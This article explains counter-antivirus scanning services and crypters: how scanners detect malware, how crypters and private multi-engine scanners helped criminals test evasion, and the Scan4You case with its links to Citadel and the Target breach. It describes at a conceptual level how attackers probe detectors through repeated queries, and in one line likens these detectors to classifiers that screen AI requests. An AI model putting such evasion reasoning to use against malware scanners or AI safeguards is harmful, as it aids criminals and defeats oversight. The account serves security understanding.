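# Counter-antivirus services, crypters and detectors that attackers can query

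## How a malware scanner decides, and what a query reveals

A counter-antivirus (CAV) service is a website where malware authors can run a file through many antivirus products at once, with a promise that the products' makers won't receive a copy. It is usually used with a crypter, which is software that encrypts or disguises a malicious program so that its stored file looks unfamiliar to scanners. *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized*, a May 2025 press release from the U.S. Department of Justice, says that together the two tools let criminals make malware undetectable and break into computers. Sellers advertise the disguised file as "fully undetectable", or FUD, but this means only that no tested engine flagged it at the time of the test.

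An antivirus engine is a detector, a system that labels an input as malicious or acceptable. Classifiers that screen requests to AI systems for misuse are also detectors. To query a detector is to submit an input and learn its label. The label is called the verdict, and it is often just "flagged" or "not flagged". One verdict reveals very little, but an attacker who can change the file and query again may collect many.

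### What a scanner can examine

The best-known method of detection is the signature, a stored pattern that identifies a known malicious file. The simplest signature is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte of the file. *Comparative Analysis of Hash-based Malware Clustering via K-Means* (2025) points out that even a slight modification changes the file's hash, so the old signature no longer matches. Vendors therefore also write signatures for shorter stretches of bytes, with gaps where the content may vary, or for several patterns that must appear together. *Signature Knowledge Shielding* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such rules as still central to antivirus software because they work fast and rarely raise false alarms. However, they only detect malware that someone has seen before, or a close relative of it. NIST, the US standards agency, warned in its 2013 *Guide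 to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops* that antivirus products work mainly from the traits of known malware and cope less well with customised attacks.

Heuristic rules allow a looser match. The engine looks for characteristics that resemble those of known malware, such as instructions typical of programs that tamper with other programs, and flags the file if it finds enough of them. According to Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus, the purpose is to catch new threats and modified versions of old ones.

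Machine learning replaces the hand-written rule with a score. Engineers train a model on files already labeled malicious or benign, and the model combines many measurements of a new file into an estimate of how likely it is to be malicious. These measurements can include the file's size, the number of sections it has, how random its bytes look, and which Windows functions it calls. The vendor picks a threshold, and the product blocks any file that scores above it.

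Signatures, heuristic rules and most of these models can work on a file without running it. A crypter helps its user against this kind of scanning, because a signature for the original program will not match an encrypted copy. But *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files* (Li, Roundy and colleagues, 2017) notes that wrapping a program this way changes its whole profile and adds the fingerprint of the wrapping tool, which is itself a hint of malice. Some engines also emulate the file, meaning that they run it briefly in a simulated computer, let it unpack itself, and scan what appears in the simulated memory.

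The scanner has much more evidence once the program actually runs. A disguised program has to decode itself before it can do anything, so its true contents appear in the computer's memory, where a memory scanner can find them. Behaviour monitoring tracks which files the program changes, which other programs it starts, and the order of these actions. A vendor can also "detonate" a suspicious file by running it in a sealed-off machine and recording the results. *FDM* (2026), a framework for choosing machine-learning malware detectors, lists heavier use of resources and a higher rate of false alarms among the drawbacks of running a file rather than just reading it. Legitimate software can trigger false alarms because it sometimes behaves oddly too. Some malware can also detect an artificial environment and avoid doing anything malicious while it is there.

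The last method, a reputation lookup, relies on knowledge from outside the file. The security product checks with its maker's servers whether a file, address or domain is known to be bad. Trend Micro, a security company, moved most of its signatures to its own servers because the growing list was burdening customers' machines. Its product sends a query when the patterns stored locally are not enough to decide. For websites, the company's servers consider factors such as a domain's age and whether it has moved around. A lookup is least effective when a file first appears, because nobody has any history for it.

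AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) gives a rough idea of what each layer contributes. The organisation tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples in March 2026. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the stored files without an internet connection and 96.8% with one. The testers then ran the files that the products had missed, which brought the share stopped at some stage to 99.79%. For one product, Panda, the three figures were 56.1%, 88.2% and 99.17%. These rates probably overstate protection against brand-new malware, because the testers stopped collecting samples at the start of February and vendors had about a month to catch up. Still, the gap between the first and last figures matters to anyone reading a FUD advertisement, because a file that passes a scan of its stored bytes has got past only part of the product.

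### Why vendors cannot flag everything unfamiliar

An antivirus product for the general public can't stop new malware by blocking every file that nobody has seen before, because unfamiliar files are normal. Some organisations do something close to this with application whitelisting, which lets only listed programs run. NIST recommends considering it for high-risk environments but warns that it may also stop harmless programs that aren't listed. An office with a fixed set of software might accept that.

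Li and colleagues studied billions of program files from 100 million computers over 12 months and found that 94% of the files were present on only one machine. Among these one-machine files, harmless ones outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1. The harmless files were unique for ordinary reasons. Microsoft's .NET system compiles programs on the user's own computer, usually producing a file unique to that computer. Some publishers put a serial number or licence key inside the program file. Others wrap their software to discourage copying, which can look to a scanner a lot like what a crypter does.

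A false positive, or false alarm, is a harmless file that a detector flags. With 80 harmless files for every malicious one, even a small error rate produces many of them. The classifier that Li and colleagues built caught 92% of the malicious one-machine files it judged, with a false-positive rate of 1.4%. If those rates held for 1,000 malicious files and 80,000 harmless ones, the classifier would catch 920 malicious files and flag 1,120 harmless ones, so most of its alarms would be false. The team's full system reduces this problem by first setting aside obviously harmless files. Vendors also can't always find out later whether a verdict was correct. Trend Micro's *Exploring the Long Tail* reports that more than 83% of the downloaded software files in its study still had no reliable label two years after they first appeared.

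False alarms cost vendors money. According to AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), a single customer report can create significant engineering and support work, and the mistake sometimes leaves the customer with lost data or an unusable system. Scanners also flag well-known software by mistake. In 2015, VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus engines, began comparing their verdicts with a list of genuine Microsoft files. Virus Bulletin's *VirusTotal project aims to remediate false positives* (2015) reported over 6,000 false positives after about a week.

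AV-Comparatives penalises products for false alarms because a vendor could otherwise easily get a high detection score with sloppy rules. In the March 2026 test, the number of false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. Kaspersky also had the better protection rate, so a product with fewer false alarms does not necessarily detect less malware than its competitors. Within any one detector, however, lowering the threshold produces more alarms on both malicious and harmless files. Vendors keep the threshold high enough that customers will tolerate the false alarms. Crypters exploit this, because a disguised file only has to resemble the many harmless files that nobody has seen before.

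### A secret that anyone can buy

Antivirus makers treat their signatures and models as trade secrets, but they have to give every customer a working copy, and criminals can be customers. An attacker who installs the product on a spare computer has a private copy of the detector. He can query it as often as the computer allows, and he doesn't need to read its database to learn from it. Yang and colleagues point out that a secret detector still leaks information through its verdicts, since someone who changes a flagged file a little at a time can work out which parts triggered the scanner. A company that runs a detector on its own servers can limit each user's queries, but it cannot count on such a limit when the scanner runs on a machine the attacker controls.

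Yang and colleagues tested one remedy on ClamAV, an open-source scanner. They added patterns solely to make the verdicts confusing, so that an attacker learns less about the real signatures when a verdict changes from "flagged" to "not flagged". The average number of queries needed by the strongest probing method they tried rose by as much as 283 times, with fewer than one additional false alarm per thousand harmless files. They do not claim that this makes extracting the signatures impossible.

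A hosted detector runs on its owner's servers, so the owner receives every query. Most modern antivirus products combine a hosted detector with software on the user's computer. According to Microsoft, if Defender's software on the computer cannot reach a clear verdict, it sends metadata (facts about the file, including several kinds of hash) to the company's servers, which can request the file itself if the metadata is not enough.

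Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) traces a real file through this process. On October 24, 2017, a user in St Petersburg downloaded newly released ransomware disguised as a Flash update. The local software flagged the file as suspicious and queried the servers. Several models there also flagged it, but with too low a probability to block it. The servers then had the user's computer lock the file, upload it and wait. The threshold that protects harmless files from being blocked had delayed the decision, but Microsoft had a copy of the new ransomware within seconds. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes another outbreak, in which a copy reached the company less than a minute after the first encounter.

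AV-Comparatives says one of the main reasons to keep part of a product in the cloud is that malware authors cannot adapt as quickly to rules they do not hold. An attacker can test with the connection switched off, which keeps the file private, but the verdict then covers only the local part of the product. In the March 2026 test, the local part alone missed nearly three times as many stored files as the full product did.

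Attackers who leave the connection on risk exposing their work to the vendor, and some have done so. Huntress' *How an Attacker's Blunder Gave Us a Rare Look* recounts how a criminal started a trial of the security company's monitoring software in 2025. The software reported on his machine as it would on any customer's, and analysts recognised the machine's name from earlier incidents. Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* describes a more recent case, in which the company discovered a private lab for testing malware against three vendors' products after a machine registered under a customer's account and set off alerts. It is hard to know how typical these cases are, because the companies could write about them only when a machine sent data back, and nobody can count the tests that ran on disconnected machines.

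### One file, tested in two places

In an invented example, a criminal has written a program that steals saved passwords and wants to know whether a particular antivirus product will stop it. He submits the file, and the product flags it. He then changes the file with a crypter and submits the new version, which passes. The table shows these steps twice, once with an offline copy of the product on his own computer and once with a hosted detector.

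| Step | What the attacker learns | What the vendor learns from a disconnected local copy | What the vendor learns from a hosted detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| He submits the original file | Nothing yet | Nothing | A file with this hash and these traits exists, and this account or machine has it |
| The verdict is "flagged" | Something in the file gives it away, though not what | Nothing | An existing rule or model works on this file |
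| He changes the file | Nothing, until he queries again | Nothing | Nothing, since the change happens on his own computer |
| He resubmits it | Nothing yet | Nothing | The same source has sent an unfamiliar file shortly after a flagged one |
| The verdict is "not flagged" | The change removed whatever the detector had relied on | Nothing | The detector has passed a file that may deserve a closer look |

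The attacker's column is the same in both arrangements, but his result may stop being true sooner with the hosted detector. With the disconnected copy, "not flagged" holds until the vendor gets the file some other way, most likely when he starts using it on victims. With the hosted detector, his query may have already given the vendor the file. If the vendor runs it in a sandbox an hour later and sees it collecting passwords, it can add a signature before the first victim receives anything.

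The vendor has the evidence it needs to notice the test, but somebody still has to look at the two queries together. The first submission looks exactly like one from an ordinary customer whose computer is infected. The second file has a new hash, so a simple comparison will not connect it with the first. Fuzzy hashes, which stay similar when files are similar, sometimes will if the disguise is shallow. The vendor also receives a vast number of unfamiliar files that are harmless.

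A pass in a private test applies only to one version of one product with one set of settings. If the test covered only the stored file, the attacker still does not know whether behaviour monitoring will flag the program when it runs. He also cannot be sure which product his victims use, so he wants verdicts from as many engines as possible.

A public multi-engine scanner runs one file through many antivirus engines and reports each verdict, but it also exposes a malware author's query to dozens of vendors at once. The best known is VirusTotal, which inspects each submission with over 70 scanners and blocklisting services, according to its *How it works*. It shares the results with the companies behind them and may pass the file itself to security firms that pay for access. CAV services offer the same breadth of verdicts and promise the privacy of a scanner disconnected from its vendor, but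 they have not always kept that promise. Trend Micro found that several large ones had switched off the feedback that would have sent it reports of file scans, but their reputation lookups of web addresses still reached its servers.

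## Crypters and the first private scanners, to 2009

Disguising malware and testing it against scanners began as separate trades, and disguise came first. It started with computer viruses, programs that spread by attaching copies of themselves to other programs. The earliest viruses made exact copies, so a single signature was enough to find every copy of a virus (Nachenberg, 1997, *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution*).

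### Viruses that rewrote themselves

Virus authors responded with encryption. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryption routine that restores it. Most of these viruses used a new key for each infection, so the body looked different every time. The routine had to stay unencrypted because it ran first, and it was the same in every copy, so researchers took their signatures from it. This worked for most encrypted viruses, but the routines were small, and a short signature is more likely to turn up by chance in a harmless program.

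In 1990 a programmer named Mark Washburn wrote viruses that generated a different decryption routine for each infection, and researchers came to call such viruses polymorphic. According to *1990 The Game Gets More Complex*, part of a history by the antivirus company Dr Solomon's, the longest sequence a scanner could search for was two bytes in the first of these viruses and one byte in a later one. An ordinary signature might be 24 bytes long. There are only 65,536 possible two-byte sequences, so each one appears in many harmless files.

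To detect these viruses, a vendor had to write a small program that tested whether the start of a file could be one of the possible routines. Many vendors could not do this. They had been copying their signatures from a newsletter, from IBM's scanner or from competitors' products. Two years later, many products still missed Washburn's viruses. Products that did detect polymorphic viruses were more likely to flag harmless files. Symantec's *Understanding and Managing Polymorphic Viruses* (1996) says that antivirus companies often had to work for days or months on a single polymorphic virus.

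The industry responded with emulation, which lets the virus decrypt itself so that an ordinary signature can find the restored body. Nachenberg, who called the method generic decryption, wrote that it let researchers add detection for a new polymorphic virus within minutes or hours. The hard part was deciding when to stop emulating. Five minutes of simulation per file would catch almost every polymorphic virus, but no customer would wait that long. A scanner that stopped after 15 instructions would miss viruses whose decryption routines begin with instructions that do nothing.

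Virus authors also began using disguises that someone else had made. In January 1992 a Bulgarian virus author known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, a component that others could attach to their own viruses to make them polymorphic. *1992 Michelangelo*, a later chapter of the Dr Solomon's history, counts only a dozen or two viruses that used it, far fewer than antivirus researchers had expected. Virus authors soon realised that a scanner able to detect one of these viruses could easily detect the rest. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses* (1992) reported that Joe Wells, a researcher at the antivirus company Certus, had detected them by looking for the engine and ignoring the virus attached to it, an approach to which crypters were later vulnerable too.

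### The crypter and its stub

A crypter disguises a finished piece of malware. Unlike the disguising code in a polymorphic virus, which travels with the virus, a crypter stays on the criminal's computer, and the criminal distributes only the file it produces. That file contains an encrypted copy of the original program and a small loader called the stub. When a victim opens the file, the stub decrypts the original program in memory and starts it. A scanner that reads the stored file finds the stub and a block of what looks like random data.

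Crypters are a type of packer, a tool that compresses or encrypts a program and adds code to restore it when it runs. Most packers were made for legitimate use. Virus Bulletin's *Exepacker blacklisting* (2007) explains that shareware authors had used them for years to save disk space and download time, while commercial publishers encrypted their programs to protect intellectual property. Some packers restore the whole program at once, but the most elaborate restore only a fragment at a time, sometimes a single instruction, which makes it much harder for a scanner to recover the original.

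Scanners recognise encrypted files by the stub. The stub has to be readable for the same reason as a virus's decryption routine, and a crypter normally puts the same stub, or a close variant, into every file it makes. Once a vendor has a signature for the stub, its product can flag all of those files without decrypting them, even if they contain malware that the vendor has never seen.

The packer Mystic Compressor shows how much malware could depend on one tool. *Malware* (2010), from the antivirus company Avast, reports that the packer's makers updated it often, and lists six detections that Avast had for its output. Other companies had been detecting files made with it under the names of many different threats, including the banking malware Zeus and several fake antivirus programs.

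### How a shared crypter wears out

A buyer wants a stub that no antivirus vendor has seen, but any other customer using the same stub may expose it to one, so a seller who finds more customers shortens the stub's useful life. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer who spreads malware has a 2% chance per day of putting a sample into a vendor's hands. A stub with one user would last 50 days on average before a vendor received a sample. With 100 users acting independently, the chance that at least one exposes it on the first day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The crypter would keep working for a while after that, because the vendor still has to notice the sample and write a signature.

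Private versions were one response. *Packer (r)evolution*, a 2008 post from the laboratory of the antivirus company Panda Security, looked at malware that had infected at least two sites between August 2007 and March 2008. It found that obscure packers were replacing well-known ones and that the share of customised packers was rising quickly, though it gives no figure. Criminals would make a variant, use it on very few samples, and have the next batch ready by the time antivirus companies could unpack it.

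In the post, Panda put part of the blame on the antivirus industry. Vendors had built their engines to unpack files made with popular packers and had started flagging any file that used certain others. Both measures gave malware authors a reason to write their own packers, but Panda still thought the measures were necessary to protect customers.

Sellers also began to treat disguise as a service that needed renewing. The seller of a later crypter, DataScrambler, promised an update within 48 hours if a file was detected, according to an advertisement reproduced by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that sellers still often promise to crypt a file again once antivirus software detects it.

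Early prices were low. eWeek's *Dirty e-Deeds Done Dirt Cheap*, citing 2007 price research by Panda's laboratory, reports that criminals could have malware hidden from specific security products for $1 to $5 per file. A do-it-yourself encryption program called Polaris cost $20, compared with $100 for a list of a million email addresses to send the malware to.

Dancho Danchev, a security researcher who followed underground markets on his blog, thought the trade in crypters had yet to prove itself commercially. In *The Commercialization of Anti Debugging Tactics in Malware* (2008), he pointed out that whenever someone started charging for such a tool, others undercut him by releasing crypters for free. He also noticed a spam business that offered crypting as just one of its services. The drawback of a free crypter for its users is that antivirus companies can download it too. Paid sellers could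 offer a stub that fewer people had.

### What detectors learn from packed files

By 2007 most malware was packed. Panda Security found that 77% of the new malware it saw that January used a runtime packer. In June, *Malware gets sneakier* (Engelbrecht, 2007) reported a figure of 78% from Panda and more than 500 types of packer. In 2008 Panda estimated that about 90% of malware was packed or obfuscated in some way.

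Numbers like these could give a vendor reason to flag every packed file, an idea Panda raised in its 2007 post. Some products that filter traffic at the edge of a company's network already did this, and according to the post, only an insignificant share of the harmless programs in Panda's catalogue were packed. One reader objected that almost all the software home users ran was compressed, and that analysts would waste time checking false alarms.

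Later measurements support the reader more than Panda. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) used about three years of data from a security company and found packing in 75% of malicious files and up to 50% of harmless ones. It also cites a study of 3 million software downloads from 2014, in which 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones used known packers. More than half of the 69 packers in that study appeared in both groups. The gap between these figures and Panda's could come from the later date or the choice of files, since a vendor's catalogue of trusted programs differs from what people download.

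Aghakhani and colleagues then tested what a machine-learning detector learns from packed files when it reads them without running them. They assembled 50,724 Windows programs found in real use. Of these, 33,681 were malicious and packed, 12,647 were harmless and packed, and 4,396 were harmless and unpacked. The researchers then packed all of the programs with nine existing packers and one of their own, producing another 341,444 files. This let them compare harmless and malicious programs packed by the same packer. The table gives results for the model type that did best in most of their experiments.

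| Files used for training | Files used for testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked harmless programs and packed malware | Packed harmless programs | The detector flagged 23.4%, against 2.64% of unpacked harmless programs |
| Harmless programs from four packers, malware from the other five | The same packers with the roles swapped | At most 12.57% of verdicts were correct |
| Both kinds of program, all from one packer | New files from that packer | False alarms and misses both stayed below 10% for each of the nine packers |
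| Both kinds of program, from eight packers | Files from the ninth | False alarms ranged from 5.16% to 83.06%, depending on the packer |
| Both kinds of program, packed in the laboratory | Packed files from real use | The detector missed 41.84% of the malware |

The swapped packers give the clearest evidence that the detector had learned to recognise packers. It did far worse than random guessing, which would have been right about half the time. With balanced training it did better than many researchers would have expected, because most packers leave some traces of the original program in the stored file. But these traces were not necessarily related to what the program does, and what the detector learned from one set of packers often failed on another.

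The last row of the table matters most to someone with a private crypter. It covers files from real use, which are the closest thing in the study to the customised stubs that Panda described, because malware authors often use custom packers. The detector missed about two in five of these files, which is a serious failure even for a detector that could only read stored files.

The researchers' own packer encrypted the entire program. At first the detector still correctly classified about 73% of the files packed with it, mostly because the harmless programs in the collection tended to be larger. After the researchers removed file size and a measure of randomness from the detector's inputs, and used a balanced set of files to choose the remaining inputs, accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. Without other information, a detector of this kind can only flag every file from such a packer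 or pass them all.

Commercial engines seem to lean towards flagging packed programs. The team took 613 programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10, packed them with Themida, which legitimate software companies use, and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them. In 2013 the researcher Lakshman Nataraj had run a similar test on Windows system files. At least ten engines flagged 96.7% of the files he packed with three less common packers, but none of the files he packed with the popular UPX drew that many flags. Engines can easily unpack UPX and inspect the program inside, which probably explains the difference.

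These results may make the products look worse than they are. In *Large scale malware collection*, a 2008 paper written partly by VirusTotal's operators, Canto, Dacier and colleagues warned that some vendors ran more aggressive settings on the site than in the products they sold, which caught more malware but also greatly increased false alarms. Even so, a small software company has a problem if ten engines flag its program.

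### What happened to files sent to VirusTotal

From June 2004, malware authors who had paid for crypting could use VirusTotal to check for free whether it had worked. VirusTotal started as an internal tool at Hispasec Sistemas, a Spanish security company that wanted to see how antivirus products handled current threats. It received 8,400 files in its first month open to the public. By 2008 it had 36 antivirus engines and was scanning almost a million files a month, about 70% of which were flagged by at least one engine.

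Canto and colleagues give the rule that decided who received a file. In general, VirusTotal sent a sample to a vendor in either of two cases:

- at least one other engine had flagged the file and the vendor's own engine had not;
- the vendor's engine had flagged the file, but only with a generic pattern or a heuristic rule.

Some vendors asked for stricter conditions, such as requiring a minimum number of other engines to flag the file. Others received as many as 10,000 samples a day.

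Under this rule, a file that every engine passed did not automatically go to anyone. The risk to a malware author came from earlier versions that some engines still flagged. If twelve engines flagged his file, the 24 vendors whose products had missed it stood to receive a copy. If he changed the file and only three engines flagged it, 33 vendors stood to receive the new version. The closer he came to a clean result, the more vendors were due a copy. A vendor receiving thousands of samples a day might not look at his file immediately, but he could not know how long it would take.

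For a while, users could tell VirusTotal not to distribute a sample. Danchev (2008), in *Quality and Assurance in Malware Attacks*, reports that the site removed this option at the beginning of 2008. By then crypting services were advertising low detection rates, and the makers of a malware kit called Shark had added a feature that submitted each new file to VirusTotal to check how many engines flagged it. Danchev presents the removal as a response to this kind of use.

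Some people kept testing on VirusTotal anyway. Boris Lau, a researcher at the antivirus company Sophos, looked for them in a week of VirusTotal submissions from September 2008. He grouped files that shared features, then looked for signs that one was a revision of another, such as related filenames, submission times and a falling number of detections. In *Race to Zero with online scanners*, Lau (2008) found 74 apparent series of tests, with 251 files in total. A typical series had three or four files, about 72 minutes apart. The number of engines that flagged the file clearly fell in only five series.

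The other 69 authors may still have succeeded. Lau's data covered only files that at least one engine had flagged, so it would not have included a version that passed every engine. He also had trouble linking files whose author had changed them with a packer, because the change was too drastic. Lau suspected that many of the people he could see were hobbyists. Professionals had good reason to avoid a site where a vendor's employee could reconstruct their work.

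### Scanners that kept files from the vendors

The obvious alternative was to install the antivirus products on one's own computer. In April 2008 Danchev described an underground tool that ran a file through 19 of them without sending it anywhere. In an October follow-up, *Quality Assurance in Malware Attacks*, Danchev (2008) dismissed a newer tool of this type, which used pirated copies of the products, as a fad. He reasoned that criminals had spent the previous two years building paid websites that did the same job. A website also saves its customers work and is cheaper overall, because one operator obtains and updates every product for all of them.

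Unlike VirusTotal, these websites already let customers schedule repeated scans and receive the results by instant message. Customers could also submit the web address from which their malware was spreading, and the service would fetch the file and report how many antivirus products detected it. One service planned to let customers adjust each product's heuristic settings and to add verdicts from behaviour monitoring.

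Mieres (2010), in *Crimeware-as-a-Service and antivirus evasion schemes*, describes a Russian service that opened in 2008 and checked files against 17 engines. Customers could have a file rechecked at intervals from three hours to three days and get a warning by email or instant message. Mieres explains that customers knew from the warning when to have the malware encrypted again with a crypter.

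The journalist Brian Krebs brought the trade to a wider audience with *Virus Scanners for Virus Authors* (Krebs, 2009), the first post on his new blog about computer crime. The post described two services. Av-check ran files through 22 products and said it deleted them immediately afterwards. Virtest promised it had switched off every feature that might send information to the antivirus companies. It also tested exploit packs, kits that attack a visitor's browser from a malicious or hacked website. Krebs noted that Virtest's owners made no effort to hide who their customers were. Both sites accepted only virtual currencies.

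| What the customer bought | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise for one malicious file, 2007 | $1 to $5 | eWeek |
| Polaris encryption software, 2007 | $20 | eWeek |
| The Russian service with 17 engines, as of January 2010 | $0.20 per check, $15 for a plan with up to ten checks a day, $20 for unlimited checks | Mieres |
| Av-check with 22 products, December 2009 | $1 per file or $40 a month | Krebs |

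The plans make more sense for customers who test repeatedly than for those who want a single verdict. A customer testing one file on Av-check every three hours, at $1 a test, would spend the price of a monthly membership in five days. Krebs (2010) explained in a second post that customers might want so many checks because authors eventually have to change or replace even files that do well at first. Scan4You, a newer service in that post, would repeat a scan as often as every hour.

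It isn't clear who built the first of these services. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* (2018) suggests that some may have begun as internal tools of criminal groups such as Rove Digital, an Estonian company that ran a large malware operation, and may later have opened to business associates and eventually to anyone who paid. This is plausible, since a group that regularly releases malware needs a private scanner anyway, and extra customers help to pay for it. VirusTotal had also started as one company's internal tool.

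Customers had to trust the promise of privacy, but many files do seem to have stayed private. IT Security Guru's *75% of Malware Uploaded on “No-Distribute” Scanners Is Unknown to Researchers* (2018) reports that three-quarters of the malware samples on such scanners never reached sites like VirusTotal. Security products may still have caught some of these files when they ran, but researchers had to wait longer to see them.

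At the end of 2009, customers still mostly bought disguise and testing separately. Jon Oberheide commented under Krebs' first post that he had seen criminals sell each service but had not yet seen anyone combine them. He was a developer of PolyPack, a research project that combined packing with feedback from antivirus engines. Jacob (2011), in *Amit Klein, Trusteer CTO Warn*, reports that the security company Trusteer later found a group selling encryption and antivirus checks in one shop, which also sold infections of victims' computers at 0.5 to 4.5 cents each.

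## Scan4You, 2009 to 2017

Scan4You was the largest counter-antivirus service that researchers knew of, and it is the best documented. It opened in 2009 and went offline in May 2017, after the authorities arrested its two operators in Latvia. At the trial in the United States, prosecutors showed the jury the operators' private messages. Trend Micro had been collecting data on the service since 2012 and later published some of it.

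### The partners and their resellers

Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs were childhood friends, according to *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (2020), in which the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit upheld Bondars' conviction. Bondars, a software developer in Riga, ran the technical side and received half the proceeds. Martisevs lived in Moscow and handled advertising, technical support and franchising, according to The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S.*, which draws on his plea documents. Customers could get help by email, Skype or the chat programs ICQ and Jabber.

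Both men had other criminal businesses. Trend Micro traces their careers to at least 2006 and links them to banking malware, the sale of stolen card data and Eva Pharmacy, a long-running spam operation that sold prescription drugs. Martisevs testified that they both also used Scan4You to develop their own malware. Their reputation probably helped them find customers, as Trend Micro also suggests, because malware authors had to trust them with unreleased programs.

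The operators advertised on hacking forums, and their website carried advertisements for other people's malware. The site's banner offered an anonymous scan. It gave an ordinary .net address, and anybody could sign up, although the appeals court places the service on the dark web. Sources differ on the number of antivirus engines, with figures from 30 to more than 35.

Other people resold Scan4You's scans under their own names. Under the franchise scheme, someone outside Russia could pay to open a scanning site in his own language that ran on Scan4You's equipment. Trend Micro names Indetectables, which served Spanish speakers, and RazorScanner, which served Germans, among the resellers. Refud.me, a medium-sized service with a British owner, also relied on Scan4You for its scans. Resellers did not have to maintain 30 antivirus products themselves, and Bondars and Martisevs gained customers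 they might not have reached through the forums they knew.

Bondars and Martisevs were less careful with their own privacy than their advertising suggested. Bondars registered domains for his banking malware with a Gmail account that contained his real name and a photograph he also used on Facebook. Scan4You's account with WebMoney, an online payment service, had the same telephone number as domains that Martisevs had registered. Bondars also kept the servers for Scan4You and Eva Pharmacy on the corporate network of a Latvian internet provider.

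### What a scan cost

A single scan cost $0.15. A customer could also run 100,000 scans a month for $30, payable by PayPal, WebMoney or Bitcoin. Someone who used the whole monthly allowance paid $0.0003 per scan, one five-hundredth of the single-scan price. If each scan covered 30 engines, that customer paid a thousandth of a cent for each engine's verdict.

Few customers can have paid as little as 0.03 cents a scan, because that required using the full monthly allowance of 100,000 scans, or submitting a file every 26 seconds, day and night. Someone who ran 1,000 scans on the same plan paid three cents for each. The plan cost less than single scans for anyone who needed more than 200 a month, but an allowance of 100,000 makes sense mainly for resellers and for programs that submit files automatically.

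Competition pushed prices down across the market. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus* reports that the price of a package of daily checks, automatic resubmission and web checks fell from $50 in 2011 to $20 in 2014. At such prices, testing a disguised file cost much less than producing it. A customer whose file was detected still had to change it, but could test it again for almost nothing.

Trend Micro used the number of scans and the price list to estimate that Scan4You could have earned up to $15,000 a month in 2013, equivalent to 500 monthly plans or 100,000 single scans. The company thought the amount might later have doubled or tripled, but still considered the business small compared with click fraud or theft from online bank accounts.

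The plea agreement suggests a lower figure. According to The Register's *Russian anti-antivirus security tester pleads guilty to certifying attack code* (2018), Martisevs agreed to hand over more than $125,000 in profits from eight years of work. If this was half of the total, the partners together made about $250,000, or roughly $2,600 a month. This is compatible with Trend Micro's figure, which estimates the most the service could have taken in before expenses, while the plea agreement covers only the profits Martisevs admitted to. But the agreement makes it less likely that the partners earned $30,000 or $45,000 a month for long.

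### Citadel and the retail breach

Scan4You mattered because of what its customers did with their results. One customer developed Citadel, a kit for building and running banking malware. Citadel appeared around January 2012 and derived from Zeus, an older kit whose source code had leaked the year before. Krebs on Security (2012) described how buyers could report faults and vote on new features. The basic package cost $2,399 plus $125 a month. It included a builder, which produced the program that buyers spread to victims, and a control panel for managing the infected computers.

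Scan4You had an application programming interface (API) that let a customer's own software submit files and collect the verdicts, so he didn't have to upload each file through the website and read the results there. According to the US Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Citadel's developer used the API to build scanning into the kit. A buyer could therefore check whether his copy would pass without knowing much about antivirus software. Malwarebytes' *Citadel* (2012) names Scan4You as a scanner that criminals used to test the builder's output.

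Citadel's sellers also charged for keeping the malware undetected. A $395 module gave buyers access to a service that updated their malware to avoid the latest signatures. Each update cost another $15, half the price of a month of scanning. It is unclear whether this service used Scan4You.

The Justice Department says criminals used Citadel to infect over 11 million computers, and that fraud losses exceeded $500 million. That is about $45 per infected computer, more than Scan4You charged for a month of service.

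The other major case at the trial was a breach at a US retailer in November 2013. The thieves submitted versions of their card-stealing program to Scan4You four times in two weeks and then deployed it over the Black Friday weekend, according to The Daily Beast. Four scans bought singly would have cost 60 cents. The thieves stole about 40 million credit and debit card numbers and about 70 million addresses, telephone numbers and other personal details. The breach cost the retailer about $292 million. Martisevs' plea documents do not name the company, but the date and description match the breach at Target.

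Some of the damage came from smaller operations. The Register describes a customer with the initials ZS who used the service to check a keylogger, a program that records what victims type. He sold it to more than 3,000 people, who may have infected over 16,000 computers with it.

These losses cannot all be attributed to Scan4You. The thieves in the retail case also had to get into the company's network and take the card numbers out without being stopped. Without Scan4You, they could have used a rival service or bought the antivirus products themselves. The four submissions are good evidence that the thieves tested their program while preparing the attack, but they do not show how the attack would have gone without the tests.

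Passing Scan4You's checks also did not guarantee that a file would go undetected on a victim's computer. Arsene, who wrote about the case for the security company Bitdefender, quotes a court document that describes users as essentially checking their files against signatures. But some victims' computers may have had weak or no protection beyond file scanning, and the customer did not need every attempt to succeed.

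The number of users is a better reason to think that Scan4You mattered. Martisevs agreed to a statement that it had thousands of users over its lifetime and scanned millions of malicious files. Without it, each user would have needed their own collection of antivirus products or another service they trusted. Trend Micro argues that such services make it easier for beginners to start in crime, and that closing them raises costs for experienced criminals. This seems right for beginners, who were the least able to build a replacement, but a group that expects to steal millions can afford a private laboratory.

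### How web addresses reached Trend Micro

Scan4You told its customers that it shared nothing with security companies. It kept this promise for files, at least with Trend Micro, but broke it for web addresses, apparently unintentionally.

When a customer submitted a new malicious program to Scan4You, Trend Micro did not learn about the file, because Scan4You had switched off the feature that reports file scans to the company. If the customer then submitted the address of the website that would spread the program, this triggered a reputation lookup, which sent the address to Trend Micro's servers.

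If nobody had reported the site, the customer learned that Trend Micro did not block it. But Trend Micro learned the site's address before the site was used in an attack, and could see which computer had sent the query.

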